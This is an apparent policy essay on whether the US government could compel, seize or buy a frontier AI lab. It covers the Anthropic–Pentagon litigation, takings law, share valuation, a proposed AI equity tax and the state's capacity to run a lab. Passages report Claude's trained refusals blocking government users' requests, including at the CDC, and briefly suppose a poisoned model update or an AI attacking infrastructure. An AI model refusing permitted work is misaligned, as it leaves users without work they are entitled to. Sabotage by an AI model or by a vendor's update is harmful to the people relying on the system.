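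The First Amendment argument is that training a model involves editorial choices, so an order to remove Claude's refusals would force Anthropic to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic curation is protected speech. The government would presumably answer that a model for military planning is a tool, and that a buyer who specifies how a tool should work does not compel anyone to speak. It could also point out that several justices in *Moody* questioned how far the protection extends. No court has settled whether training counts as speech.

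**The whole company.** Title I gives the president no power to transfer a company's shares, and Title II is no longer in force. A president's best remaining option would be to issue a series of orders allocating a lab's computers and its researchers' services to the government, until the lab had little left to decide. Each order might look defensible by itself, but a judge who saw them all together would probably ask where Congress had authorised the president to run the company, a question Truman's lawyers could not answer. The Act also bars presidents from using Title I to control the general civilian distribution of a material unless they first find that it is scarce and essential to defence.

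### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

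In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

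On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. That designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from certain government work. Alternatively, he might use the DPA to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin and Rozenshtein both noted that the threats conflict, because one implies that the company is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it.

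Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Hegseth followed with the supply-chain-risk designation and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. The formal letter reached the company on 4 March. That same day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

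The government had dropped the harder of its two threats. It never ordered Anthropic to hand over an unrestricted Claude.

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two laws, one from 2010 and one from 2018, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic sued over the rest in San Francisco, where Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March while the case continued. The government appealed a week later, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026).

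The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

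Lin's final ruling, issued in San Francisco on 27 August, favoured Anthropic on nearly every point. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access Claude, change it or shut it off once the military had installed it. The government had argued otherwise in March, but later relied instead on the risk that Anthropic would deliver a poisoned update, while conceding that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models. Its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was distrust, based partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

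Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a hearing beforehand. She also found that the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. She found no sign that officials had considered milder measures, which the law requires them to do. And the 2010 law gave Hegseth no power to order the military's suppliers to boycott Anthropic.

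Four weeks later the appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic said the law meant hostile states and other bad actors. The majority used dictionary definitions, reading "manipulate" as to control skilfully and "deny" as to decline to grant. It based its decision on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

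On that reading the Pentagon's case was fairly strong. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Lin had looked at much the same events and found them less significant. The refusals she discussed occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

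At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This is a real concern, but it applies to every frontier model, so it is a poor reason to exclude only one.

The two courts also disagreed about speech. Lin thought the government was retaliating against a critic, while the D.C. Circuit held that it was responding to the company's refusal to accept a contract term the government considered essential. The majority also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. It left the president and the defence secretary to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

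Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as a defence against "nefarious actors" who use deception. CCIA quotes her warning that, under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would count as a supply-chain risk. Her reading seems closer to what Congress was worried about. The law's list begins with sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions, which have little in common with a restriction that the seller has written into the contract. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly complains that the majority gave a dictionary more weight than Congress's own words about the threat.

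On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Refusing to buy and giving orders

Both courts accepted that the Pentagon can choose its own suppliers. Even Lin, who found the measures against Anthropic "illegal and baseless", left the government free to end its contracts with the company by lawful means. As Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* observed, the Pentagon could have done so through ordinary procurement instead of a rarely used statute, and might then have avoided most of the litigation.

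Anthropic brought a claim based on *Youngstown*, arguing that Trump had no authority from Congress or the Constitution to tell every agency to stop using Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the claim, holding that Anthropic had not shown that he clearly lacked that authority. Unlike Truman in 1952, who was giving orders about other people's steel mills, Trump was telling the government's own agencies which software to use. Judge Lin still struck down the agencies' orders to stop using Claude because she thought the motive and the procedure were unlawful.

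A boycott can still do a lot of damage to a company, but it does not give the state control. According to Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, the measures would have cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But if the Pentagon stops buying Claude, Anthropic keeps the weights, the researchers and every decision about the next model, and the Pentagon loses whatever influence it had as a customer. A government that wanted the final say would have to issue a command, and the two rulings give it no new power to do that.

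### Doubtful threats and real emergencies

A threat to issue an order can work even if a court would eventually reject the order. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth did not need to win a case about the DPA, only to make the threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. Wilfully disobeying an order under Title I is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. A frontier lab could easily pay the fine, but its executives would take the risk of prison seriously. Rozenshtein thought Anthropic would most likely comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order, which can take only days.

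The evidence from February is mixed. By then other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too, though they may just have wanted the business. Anthropic refused despite both threats, but the next company might not. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the September ruling leaves American companies open to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic was arguing its own case, but a company deciding whether to refuse will read the ruling in much the same way.

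For a frontier lab, even a few days of compliance might be too long. Truman's government held the steel mills for eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled, and the owners got them back in working order. But model weights are files, and officials who obtained them under an unlawful order could copy them within hours. A judge could tell the government to delete its copies, but the lab could never be sure that it had. A president who cared more about getting the weights than keeping the company might accept losing in court two months later.

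Judges also allow the government to do more in emergencies. During the Second World War the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, a decision it has since repudiated. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) it upheld the president's suspension of American companies' legal claims against Iran, which was part of the deal that ended the hostage crisis. No statute expressly gave him that power, but Congress had long tolerated similar settlements, and the Court treated this as a kind of consent. The D.C. Circuit showed similar deference in its remark about an active military conflict. If an AI system were attacking hospitals or power stations, few judges would be quick to stop the president from shutting down the computers it ran on.

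*Youngstown* is the best evidence that courts can limit a president's power in an emergency, because the Court ruled against the president in the middle of a war. Justice Jackson thought the framers of the Constitution suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". Judges are more likely to tolerate something brief and narrow, such as switching off one model for a week, than open-ended control of a company. In an emergency a president might well hold a lab for several weeks, but he would almost certainly need an act of Congress to run it for years, and Congress would also have to fund it.

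## What the government would have to pay

In American law, the government can usually take a private company if Congress has authorised the seizure and the government pays. The payment requirement comes from the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which reads "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation". Porcaro observes that the clause does not otherwise limit what the government can seize, and that it covers land, patents and corporate stock. A lab that won its case under the clause would normally get money, and the government would keep the lab.

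### When the government owes anything

A frontier lab's shares and buildings are property, but much of its value lies in secrets. The leading case on whether secrets are property too is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto made pesticides and had to give test data to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell them. The agency could use the data to assess competitors' products and publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property if state law treats them as property, and that disclosing them can be a taking. But Monsanto had a good claim only for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality. After that, companies knew from the law what the agency might do with their data, and Monsanto still submitted it to get its licences.

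Model weights and unpublished training methods are trade secrets in much the same way. If officials copied a lab's weights, the lab would still have its own copy but would lose the power to exclude others, which gives a trade secret most of its value. A government that could wait might owe less if it followed the example of the pesticide law. Congress could require every lab to deposit its weights with an agency before releasing a model, and state plainly how the agency might use them. A lab that then released a model might have little claim to compensation.

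The government can also make property less valuable without owing anything. In *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), the owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys on top of it, and the city refused because the station was a landmark. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not a taking. Owners rarely win such cases, in which judges weigh how much the owner loses, how far the rule upsets the expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government took.

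Owners have a much stronger claim to compensation when the government takes their property than when it restricts how they use it. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a scheme to support raisin prices, under which growers had to turn over part of their crop, 47% of it in one year. The government had to pay because it took the raisins. It probably would have owed nothing if it had capped raisin sales instead, even with much the same effect on the growers' income. The Court also refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special favour like Monsanto's licences, because "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A lab whose prospectus warns of human extinction would have trouble drawing the same distinction between its product and pesticides.

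Amodei's proposed power to block a dangerous model resembles the landmark rule. The lab would still own the model, and it would struggle to call the restriction a surprise after publicly asking for it. The state might not have to pay for destroying a model either. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia made landowners cut down red cedars that carried a disease of apple trees, and the Court required no compensation for the loss of the standing trees. A government that believed the founders and wanted a model deleted might therefore owe very little if it could convince a judge that the danger was real, but it would owe far more if it wanted to keep the model and use it.

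The requirement that property be taken for "public use" is not much of an obstacle. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), a Connecticut city condemned Susette Kelo's house for a private development that it hoped would bring jobs. The Supreme Court allowed this by five votes to four, because it reads "public use" to include any public purpose. Preventing a catastrophe would be easier to justify as a public purpose than creating jobs.

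Just compensation usually means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1910 that compensation depends on what the owner has lost, not what the taker has gained. However much the armed forces valued a lab, the government would owe only what its owners could have sold it for.

A takeover by command can cost the government money too. In 1943 the US government took over coal mines to prevent a strike. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court made it compensate one company for losses from a wage increase that officials ordered while they held its mine.

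### The price of one lab

Porcaro imagines a company with 100 million shares at $2 each. The government need not pay the full $200 million for it. It could take 51% of the shares for $102 million and then hire and fire the board. The remaining shareholders might sue, arguing that the government had in effect taken their shares too. Porcaro thinks they would have a better case if the government shut the company down than if it ran the business more or less as before. A government acting on the founders' warnings might therefore face a stronger claim, since it might well want to shut something down.

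When Porcaro wrote, Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, at which 51% would cost $714 billion. The shares sold for more than that. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reports a price of $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, they opened on 19 November at $111.50, briefly making Anthropic worth more than $2 trillion. The following week they fell as low as $73.85, then closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Scaling from the $1.5 trillion valuation gives these prices for a takeover:

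| Share price | Whole company | 51% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $73.85 (low in late November) | $1.33 trillion | $0.68 trillion |
| $83 (offer price, 18 November) | $1.50 trillion | $0.77 trillion |
| $106.45 (close on 30 November) | $1.92 trillion | $0.98 trillion |

Buying all of Anthropic at the offer price would cost about 1.7 times what the United States spent on national defence in the 2024 fiscal year, which was about $870 billion. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still be in private hands.

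Even these figures might be too low. The public bought 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), or about 6% of the company. The other shareholders could argue that the price of a small stake understates the value of the whole, because the buyer of an entire company normally pays extra for control.

Congress has approved spending on this scale before. The main Covid relief act, passed in March 2020 within weeks of the first lockdowns, cost about $2.2 trillion. A purchase would also give the government the company's assets, including the $131 billion in cash that Mowshowitz reports Anthropic had before the share sale.

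At first, Anthropic's profit would not cover the interest on the money borrowed to buy it. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, or about $7.4 billion in profit a year at that rate. If the government borrowed $1.5 trillion at 4%, it would pay $60 billion a year in interest. Investors accept a price like this because they expect Anthropic to grow very fast, so a government that took over the lab to slow it down would be paying for growth it meant to prevent.

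The purchase price would not include all the computers either. The government could condemn data centres like any other building, but labs rent much of their computing from other companies. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A new owner would have to honour these contracts, renegotiate them or compensate the other companies.

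### The two shares that control Anthropic

Buying 51% of Anthropic's ordinary shares would not give the government control, because those shares carry so few of the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock. The public buys Class A, which has one vote per share. Class N, held mainly by business partners such as Amazon and Google, has the same economic rights but generally no vote. Employees other than the founders get Class E, which has a vote on a few matters and no claim on profits.

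The holders of two shares control the company. A firm owned by the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The only Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees can use it to elect a majority of the board. Neither share has any economic rights. A government that bought 51% of Class A would get about 25% of the general vote, and even if it bought every Class A share, it could still be outvoted by the founders' firm.

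Porcaro suggests that the government could seize just Anthropic's Class F and Class T shares. It would then control the company without buying any of the stock that gives investors a claim on its profits. The government would probably still owe some compensation, since that control is worth something, but Porcaro thinks the amount might be "downright affordable".

Holmes's rule about the owner's loss supports this argument. The founders would keep their Class A shares, which Lichtenberg (2026) puts at about 240 million each in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. At the offer price, each founder's shares would be worth about $20 billion. The trustees have no financial stake to lose. But nobody has ever bought or sold either control share, so a judge would have no market price to use. If the judge valued control at 2% of the company's value,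 the government would owe $30 billion. At 30%, a fairly typical premium when one public company buys another, it would owe $450 billion. Porcaro's plan would be a bargain at $30 billion, but $450 billion is about half of what the government spends on defence in a year.

A judge might also reject the plan's premise that the government could get a company worth $1.5 trillion by paying for two pieces of paper, and could decide to value the company instead. Porcaro concedes that the approach would be fairly novel and that a court might view it sceptically.

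The other shareholders would sue as well, as AIG's did after the government took most of that insurer in 2008. Porcaro thinks their case might be surprisingly weak. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put its stated purpose ahead of profit, and the S-1 warned investors that the trust might act against their financial interests. These shareholders also never controlled the company, so they could not claim to have lost control of it. However, if officials used the two shares to stop Anthropic selling its models, the investors would lose nearly everything, and a court might be much more sympathetic to them.

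The government would need both the Class T and Class F shares. With Class T alone it could choose most of the directors, but Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. If the government took that share and the founders then left the holding company, lawyers could argue about whether the share still existed. Congress could settle the point in the law that authorised the seizure, but it might find it simpler to write new rules for who controls the AI company.

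### Senator Sanders's 50% stake

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would give the government half of every large AI company without paying for it. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, including data centres, chips, advanced robotics and models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Each would owe the Treasury the 50% stake as a one-time tax, payable in its own shares. A company with other lines of business would first have to split off its AI business. A seven-person commission, appointed by the president from lists supplied by congressional leaders, would vote the shares.

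The case for the bill starts with the claim that AI companies built their products from other people's writing, art and code, mostly without asking. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, adds that the public must be able to slow AI down, and estimates that the fund could start by paying every American more than $1,000 a year. The idea came from two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they argue that a tax in shares would fall on the people best able to pay, and that a statute would be more open and harder to undo than private deals between the companies and the White House. They report that Sam Altman told Sanders he agreed in principle with some public ownership, though not 50%.

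The bill would stop just short of a takeover. The Treasury must receive shares in exact proportion to each class, so Anthropic would presumably have to issue a second Class F share and a second Class T share. The commission would then hold exactly half the votes on every decision. It could block anything that needed a majority, as Sanders promises, but it could not pass anything alone.

Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that the plan is plainly unconstitutional, because stock is private property and seizing half of it without payment is confiscation. Taking only part of someone's property is no defence. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court found a taking when a New York law made a landlord accept a small cable box on the roof. Somin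 also argues that calling the seizure a tax doesn't make it constitutional, since the government could then take over a house by calling that a tax payable in land-use rights. Huddleston and DeHaven agree in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* (2026).

Somin wrote on 5 June, before Sanders published the bill's text, which requires companies to pay in newly issued shares. Shareholders would therefore keep the shares they already own. In Porcaro's hypothetical company, the Treasury would receive 100 million new shares, and the value of each existing share would fall from $2 to $1. Shareholders would lose $100 million whether they surrendered shares or had them diluted, so this drafting would probably not persuade a judge who already saw the bill as a seizure.

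Taxes, however high, are not normally takings, and the Supreme Court repeated this in 2013. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that Congress can collect a tax in shares. They rely on *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929), in which the Court let Maryland require oyster packers to pay a tax in empty shells, which the state put back in Chesapeake Bay for young oysters to grow on.

The oyster case looks weaker since the raisin decision. The majority in *Horne* said that Maryland's wild oysters had belonged to the state, so the packers were returning a little of what the state had let them take, whereas the raisins had always belonged to the growers. Sanders's bill declares that AI is "a public resource", and if judges accepted this, an AI company would look more like an oyster packer. But Maryland owned its oysters under existing law before anyone packed them, while Congress would be announcing a public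 claim to AI after investors had paid for it. Maryland also asked for a tenth of the shells and sought no say in how the packers ran their business.

A separate problem would remain even if the courts called the bill a tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable for a tax on a few companies concentrated in California. Excise taxes on an activity are exempt, and the bill labels its tax an excise. But Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity* quotes Sanders telling the Senate that the tax would fall on "the stock" and not on profits. Opponents would cite this to argue that the tax is really a direct tax on property.

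Somin probably has the better argument under current law, mainly because the bill is openly meant to give the government control as well as revenue. If the courts agreed, the government would have to pay for the shares or give them up. Half of Anthropic alone would cost $750 billion at the offer price.

The revenue is also in doubt. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, points out that AI companies do not typically pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell its shares to raise cash and would lose influence as it did so. Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar who is broadly sympathetic, thinks a "golden share", which gives its holder special control rights however small the holding, is more important. A golden share would suit a government worried about catastrophe better than half the profits would, and for the reasons Porcaro gives, it might also cost much less if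 a court ordered compensation.

### Who finds the money, and on what date

Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only if Congress has passed a law providing it, called an appropriation. Justice William Douglas gave this as a reason for ruling against Truman in the steel case. He argued that a seizure obliges the government to pay, and since only Congress can raise the money, only Congress can authorise the seizure.

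The Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation, offers a partial way round this. It pays most court awards against the federal government, with no new vote and no upper limit. A president with some statute to cite could in theory seize a lab, let the shareholders sue, and have the fund pay them years later. *Monsanto* would help, because the Court refused to block the government's use of the company's data when Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards. But judges read a vague statute narrowly if a broad reading would commit the Treasury to paying for seizures that Congress never discussed. The D.C. Circuit did this in 1994, when it held that regulators could not make telephone companies house their competitors' equipment, and it would surely hesitate to read a vague statute as authorizing a seizure that could cost $1.5 trillion.

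The valuation date matters almost as much as the method. Courts normally value property on the day the government takes it, but by then a public company's shares would have been reacting to the news for weeks. The price would rise if traders expected a generous payment and fall if they expected a low one. If the government paid shareholders the market price on that day, the expectation of a low payment would therefore lower the payment itself.

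Courts try to avoid this by ignoring price changes that the government caused. During the Second World War, the government requisitioned tugboats after its demand had driven up their price, and in *United States v. Cors* (1949) the Supreme Court held that it need not pay for that increase. Federal law directs agencies that buy land to disregard such decreases as well as increases. A court would probably apply the same principle to shares and look for a price from before the announcement.

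For Anthropic, that choice would be very expensive. Its market value at the close on 30 November was about $590 billion above its late-November low, and no seizure was in prospect on either date. The founders' warnings would not lower the price much, because the prospectus already included them when investors paid $83 a share. If researchers and customers left once officials announced a seizure, the government would probably still owe the earlier price for a less valuable lab.

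## Whether the state could run the project once it had it

The lab's remaining value after a seizure would depend largely on whether the government could run it. Officials would have to judge how dangerous a model is, protect its weights from theft, and operate it for the people who rely on it. To stay ahead of competitors, they would also have to build the next model. The US government has some capacity to judge, secure and operate models, but it has never built a frontier model.

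### Judging a model

The government's main body for judging AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the figure at about $15 million in July, because CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two budget years, the second of which ended on 30 September.

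IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads. At that rate, the $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computers. *Careers at CAISI*, a page last updated in September by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists six teams. None of them is hiring, and all jobs require US citizenship.

CAISI has no permanent director either. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, and the next director resigned after a few months. CAISI is small, and in October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

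Transformer reports that many people think CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models. But the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. The British institute has more than three times as many staff, which may fully explain the difference.

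Other agencies can help. By May 2026 a federal taskforce on AI and national security had members from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The government also has classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that no company can match. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) argues that, to test frontier models, the government still lacks access to the models, the latest methods and the developers' talent. Seizing a lab would give it the models on the first day, along with whatever methods the staff had written down, but it would have the staff only for as long as they stayed.

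CAISI's budget would be the easiest thing to fix. IFP estimates that CAISI could do everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it with $84 million a year. The White House has requested $27 million for the 2027 budget year, though its science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop. If the government could find $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, it could easily find $84 million for CAISI, but hiring the people would take longer.

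### A century of federal pay

The top salary on the ordinary federal scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025. Meta has lured researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with packages worth tens of millions of dollars, according to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, whose author, publishing as jhallard, spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab. An employee on the top federal salary would need about a century to earn $20 million.

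Agencies can pay some senior scientists more than the federal pay cap, but nothing close to what industry pays. OpenAI has proposed giving CAISI the flexible hiring powers that the government used for its semiconductor programme. Khan points out that these powers would speed up hiring but wouldn't close the pay gap with industry.

jhallard says a surprising number of the most important researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and care more about the mission, their standing and how interesting the work is than about pay. That may help CAISI recruit a few people of Christiano's calibre, but it also means that a government could match every salary in a seized lab and still lose the people it most needed.

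### Guarding a model and keeping it running

The government has protected nuclear designs and intelligence sources for decades, and it has more experience with foreign spies than most companies. But in 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA). Other hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. A model like Mythos would be much more valuable to steal than those tools were.

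Strict security would also make the lab harder to staff. Many frontier researchers are in the United States on visas, and requiring citizenship or security clearances would exclude some of them.

Operating a finished model is easier than building one. The armed forces already operate Claude themselves to some extent. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not change Claude or shut it off once the military had installed it. They still need the company for harder work. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China.

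The government's own computers could run a model for officials but would struggle to replace a lab's. The Energy Department's El Capitan, the world's fastest supercomputer when it opened in 2024, has about 44,000 accelerator chips. In October 2025 Nvidia announced a 100,000-chip machine for the department. The same month, Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's chips. The chips differ, so the comparison is rough, but the million chips were one company's order from one supplier. A government that took over a lab would probably have to keep renting the same data centres.

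Testing a model takes much less computing than training one. Khan thinks the scarce resources for testing are expert staff and classified computing environments, which the government would have to procure and secure before it could test models on secret material.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Building the next model is hardest because so much of what a lab knows is tacit knowledge, which people and teams have but haven't written down. The US government has lost such knowledge before. In the 2000s it wanted to refurbish the W76, a submarine missile warhead, and needed a secret material called Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2009 that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost all the experts had left.

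Engineers built a new plant and recreated the old process as well as they could, but the material came out wrong. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which modern cleaning methods removed. The original makers had not known the impurity mattered, so better records might not have helped.

jhallard describes frontier labs in rather similar terms. Experiments succeed for reasons nobody can explain, and a promising training run can disappoint and take painstaking work to diagnose. Researchers choose some of the settings for very expensive runs by intuition. A government that seized the code would get those settings but often not the reasons for them, which it would need when a larger run on different chips went wrong.

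Meta's experience suggests that an organization cannot assemble this knowledge with money alone. When jhallard wrote in early 2026, Meta had hired expensive recruits but had not caught back up with the leading labs. In November, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But Meta was trying to build a new team from members of several old ones, whereas a government would start with a team that already worked and would have to keep it together.

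### Why the staff can leave

The Takings Clause lets the government acquire a lab's property, but not its employees. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, and in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) the Supreme Court relied on it to strike down a law that in effect made it a crime to take an advance on wages and then quit. An order under the Defense Production Act would bind the lab as a company, but any of its engineers could still resign. California does not enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor, so they could be working for another lab within days.

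Congress could discourage researchers from leaving by classifying the lab's methods, so that a former employee who used them elsewhere risked prosecution. In theory it could even draft researchers, because the Supreme Court held in 1918 that conscription is not involuntary servitude. jhallard adds that officials could speed up or hold back visas to push people towards favoured labs. These measures might keep researchers away from competitors, but they would not make anyone work hard or have good ideas.

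### From access to an empty prize

jhallard uses a thought experiment to show how a government might gain control of a lab and ruin it in the process. It begins with something like the Pentagon's real dispute with Anthropic and then invents the rest. The author knows such labs from the inside but expects many of the details to prove wrong.

The government first demands access to the lab's current model without the disputed restrictions, and gets it. Within three months that model is no longer among the best, so officials demand the newest one and get it on the same terms. The new model still refuses some military and surveillance work because the lab trained the refusals into the weights. The officials then try to set the lab's direction by ordering a version without the refusals. The lab protests that no such product exists and that nobody can properly specify it, but has to comply after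 a legal fight.

Staff slow down without going on strike. They work fewer late nights, write to each other more formally and document decisions in case someone blames them later. The new version takes twice as long as it should. Then three or four important people leave within a month, probably beginning with senior alignment researchers, whose work the order has undone. Managers have to reorganise their teams, which slows projects that have nothing to do with the government.

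Investors begin to worry that the government will take the lab's technology. The lab's valuation falls, and it struggles to raise money for the computing it has already agreed to buy. Because the lab's collapse would hurt the big cloud companies, the government guarantees its debts and takes seats on the board in return. This gives officials control, but their reporting rules and security clearances slow the lab further. Employees who joined for the money leave as their shares lose value, customers move to better models, and the lab the government now controls falls behind the frontier.

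Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon partly tests this scenario, in which the threat of intervention is enough to start cutting off a lab's funding. Anthropic later sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so the part about investors looks too pessimistic, at least for a threat the government did not carry out. The part about staff remains untested, because officials never forced Anthropic to retrain Claude.

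Who leaves would also depend on what the government wanted. Alignment researchers might well resign over an order to remove safeguards, but some of them, perhaps including signatories of the July letter, might welcome a takeover meant to make AI safer. Under that kind of takeover, the people most eager to build the next model would have more reason to leave. If the government took over every American lab at once, they would have fewer other places to work, though many could afford to retire.

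### A three-month lead

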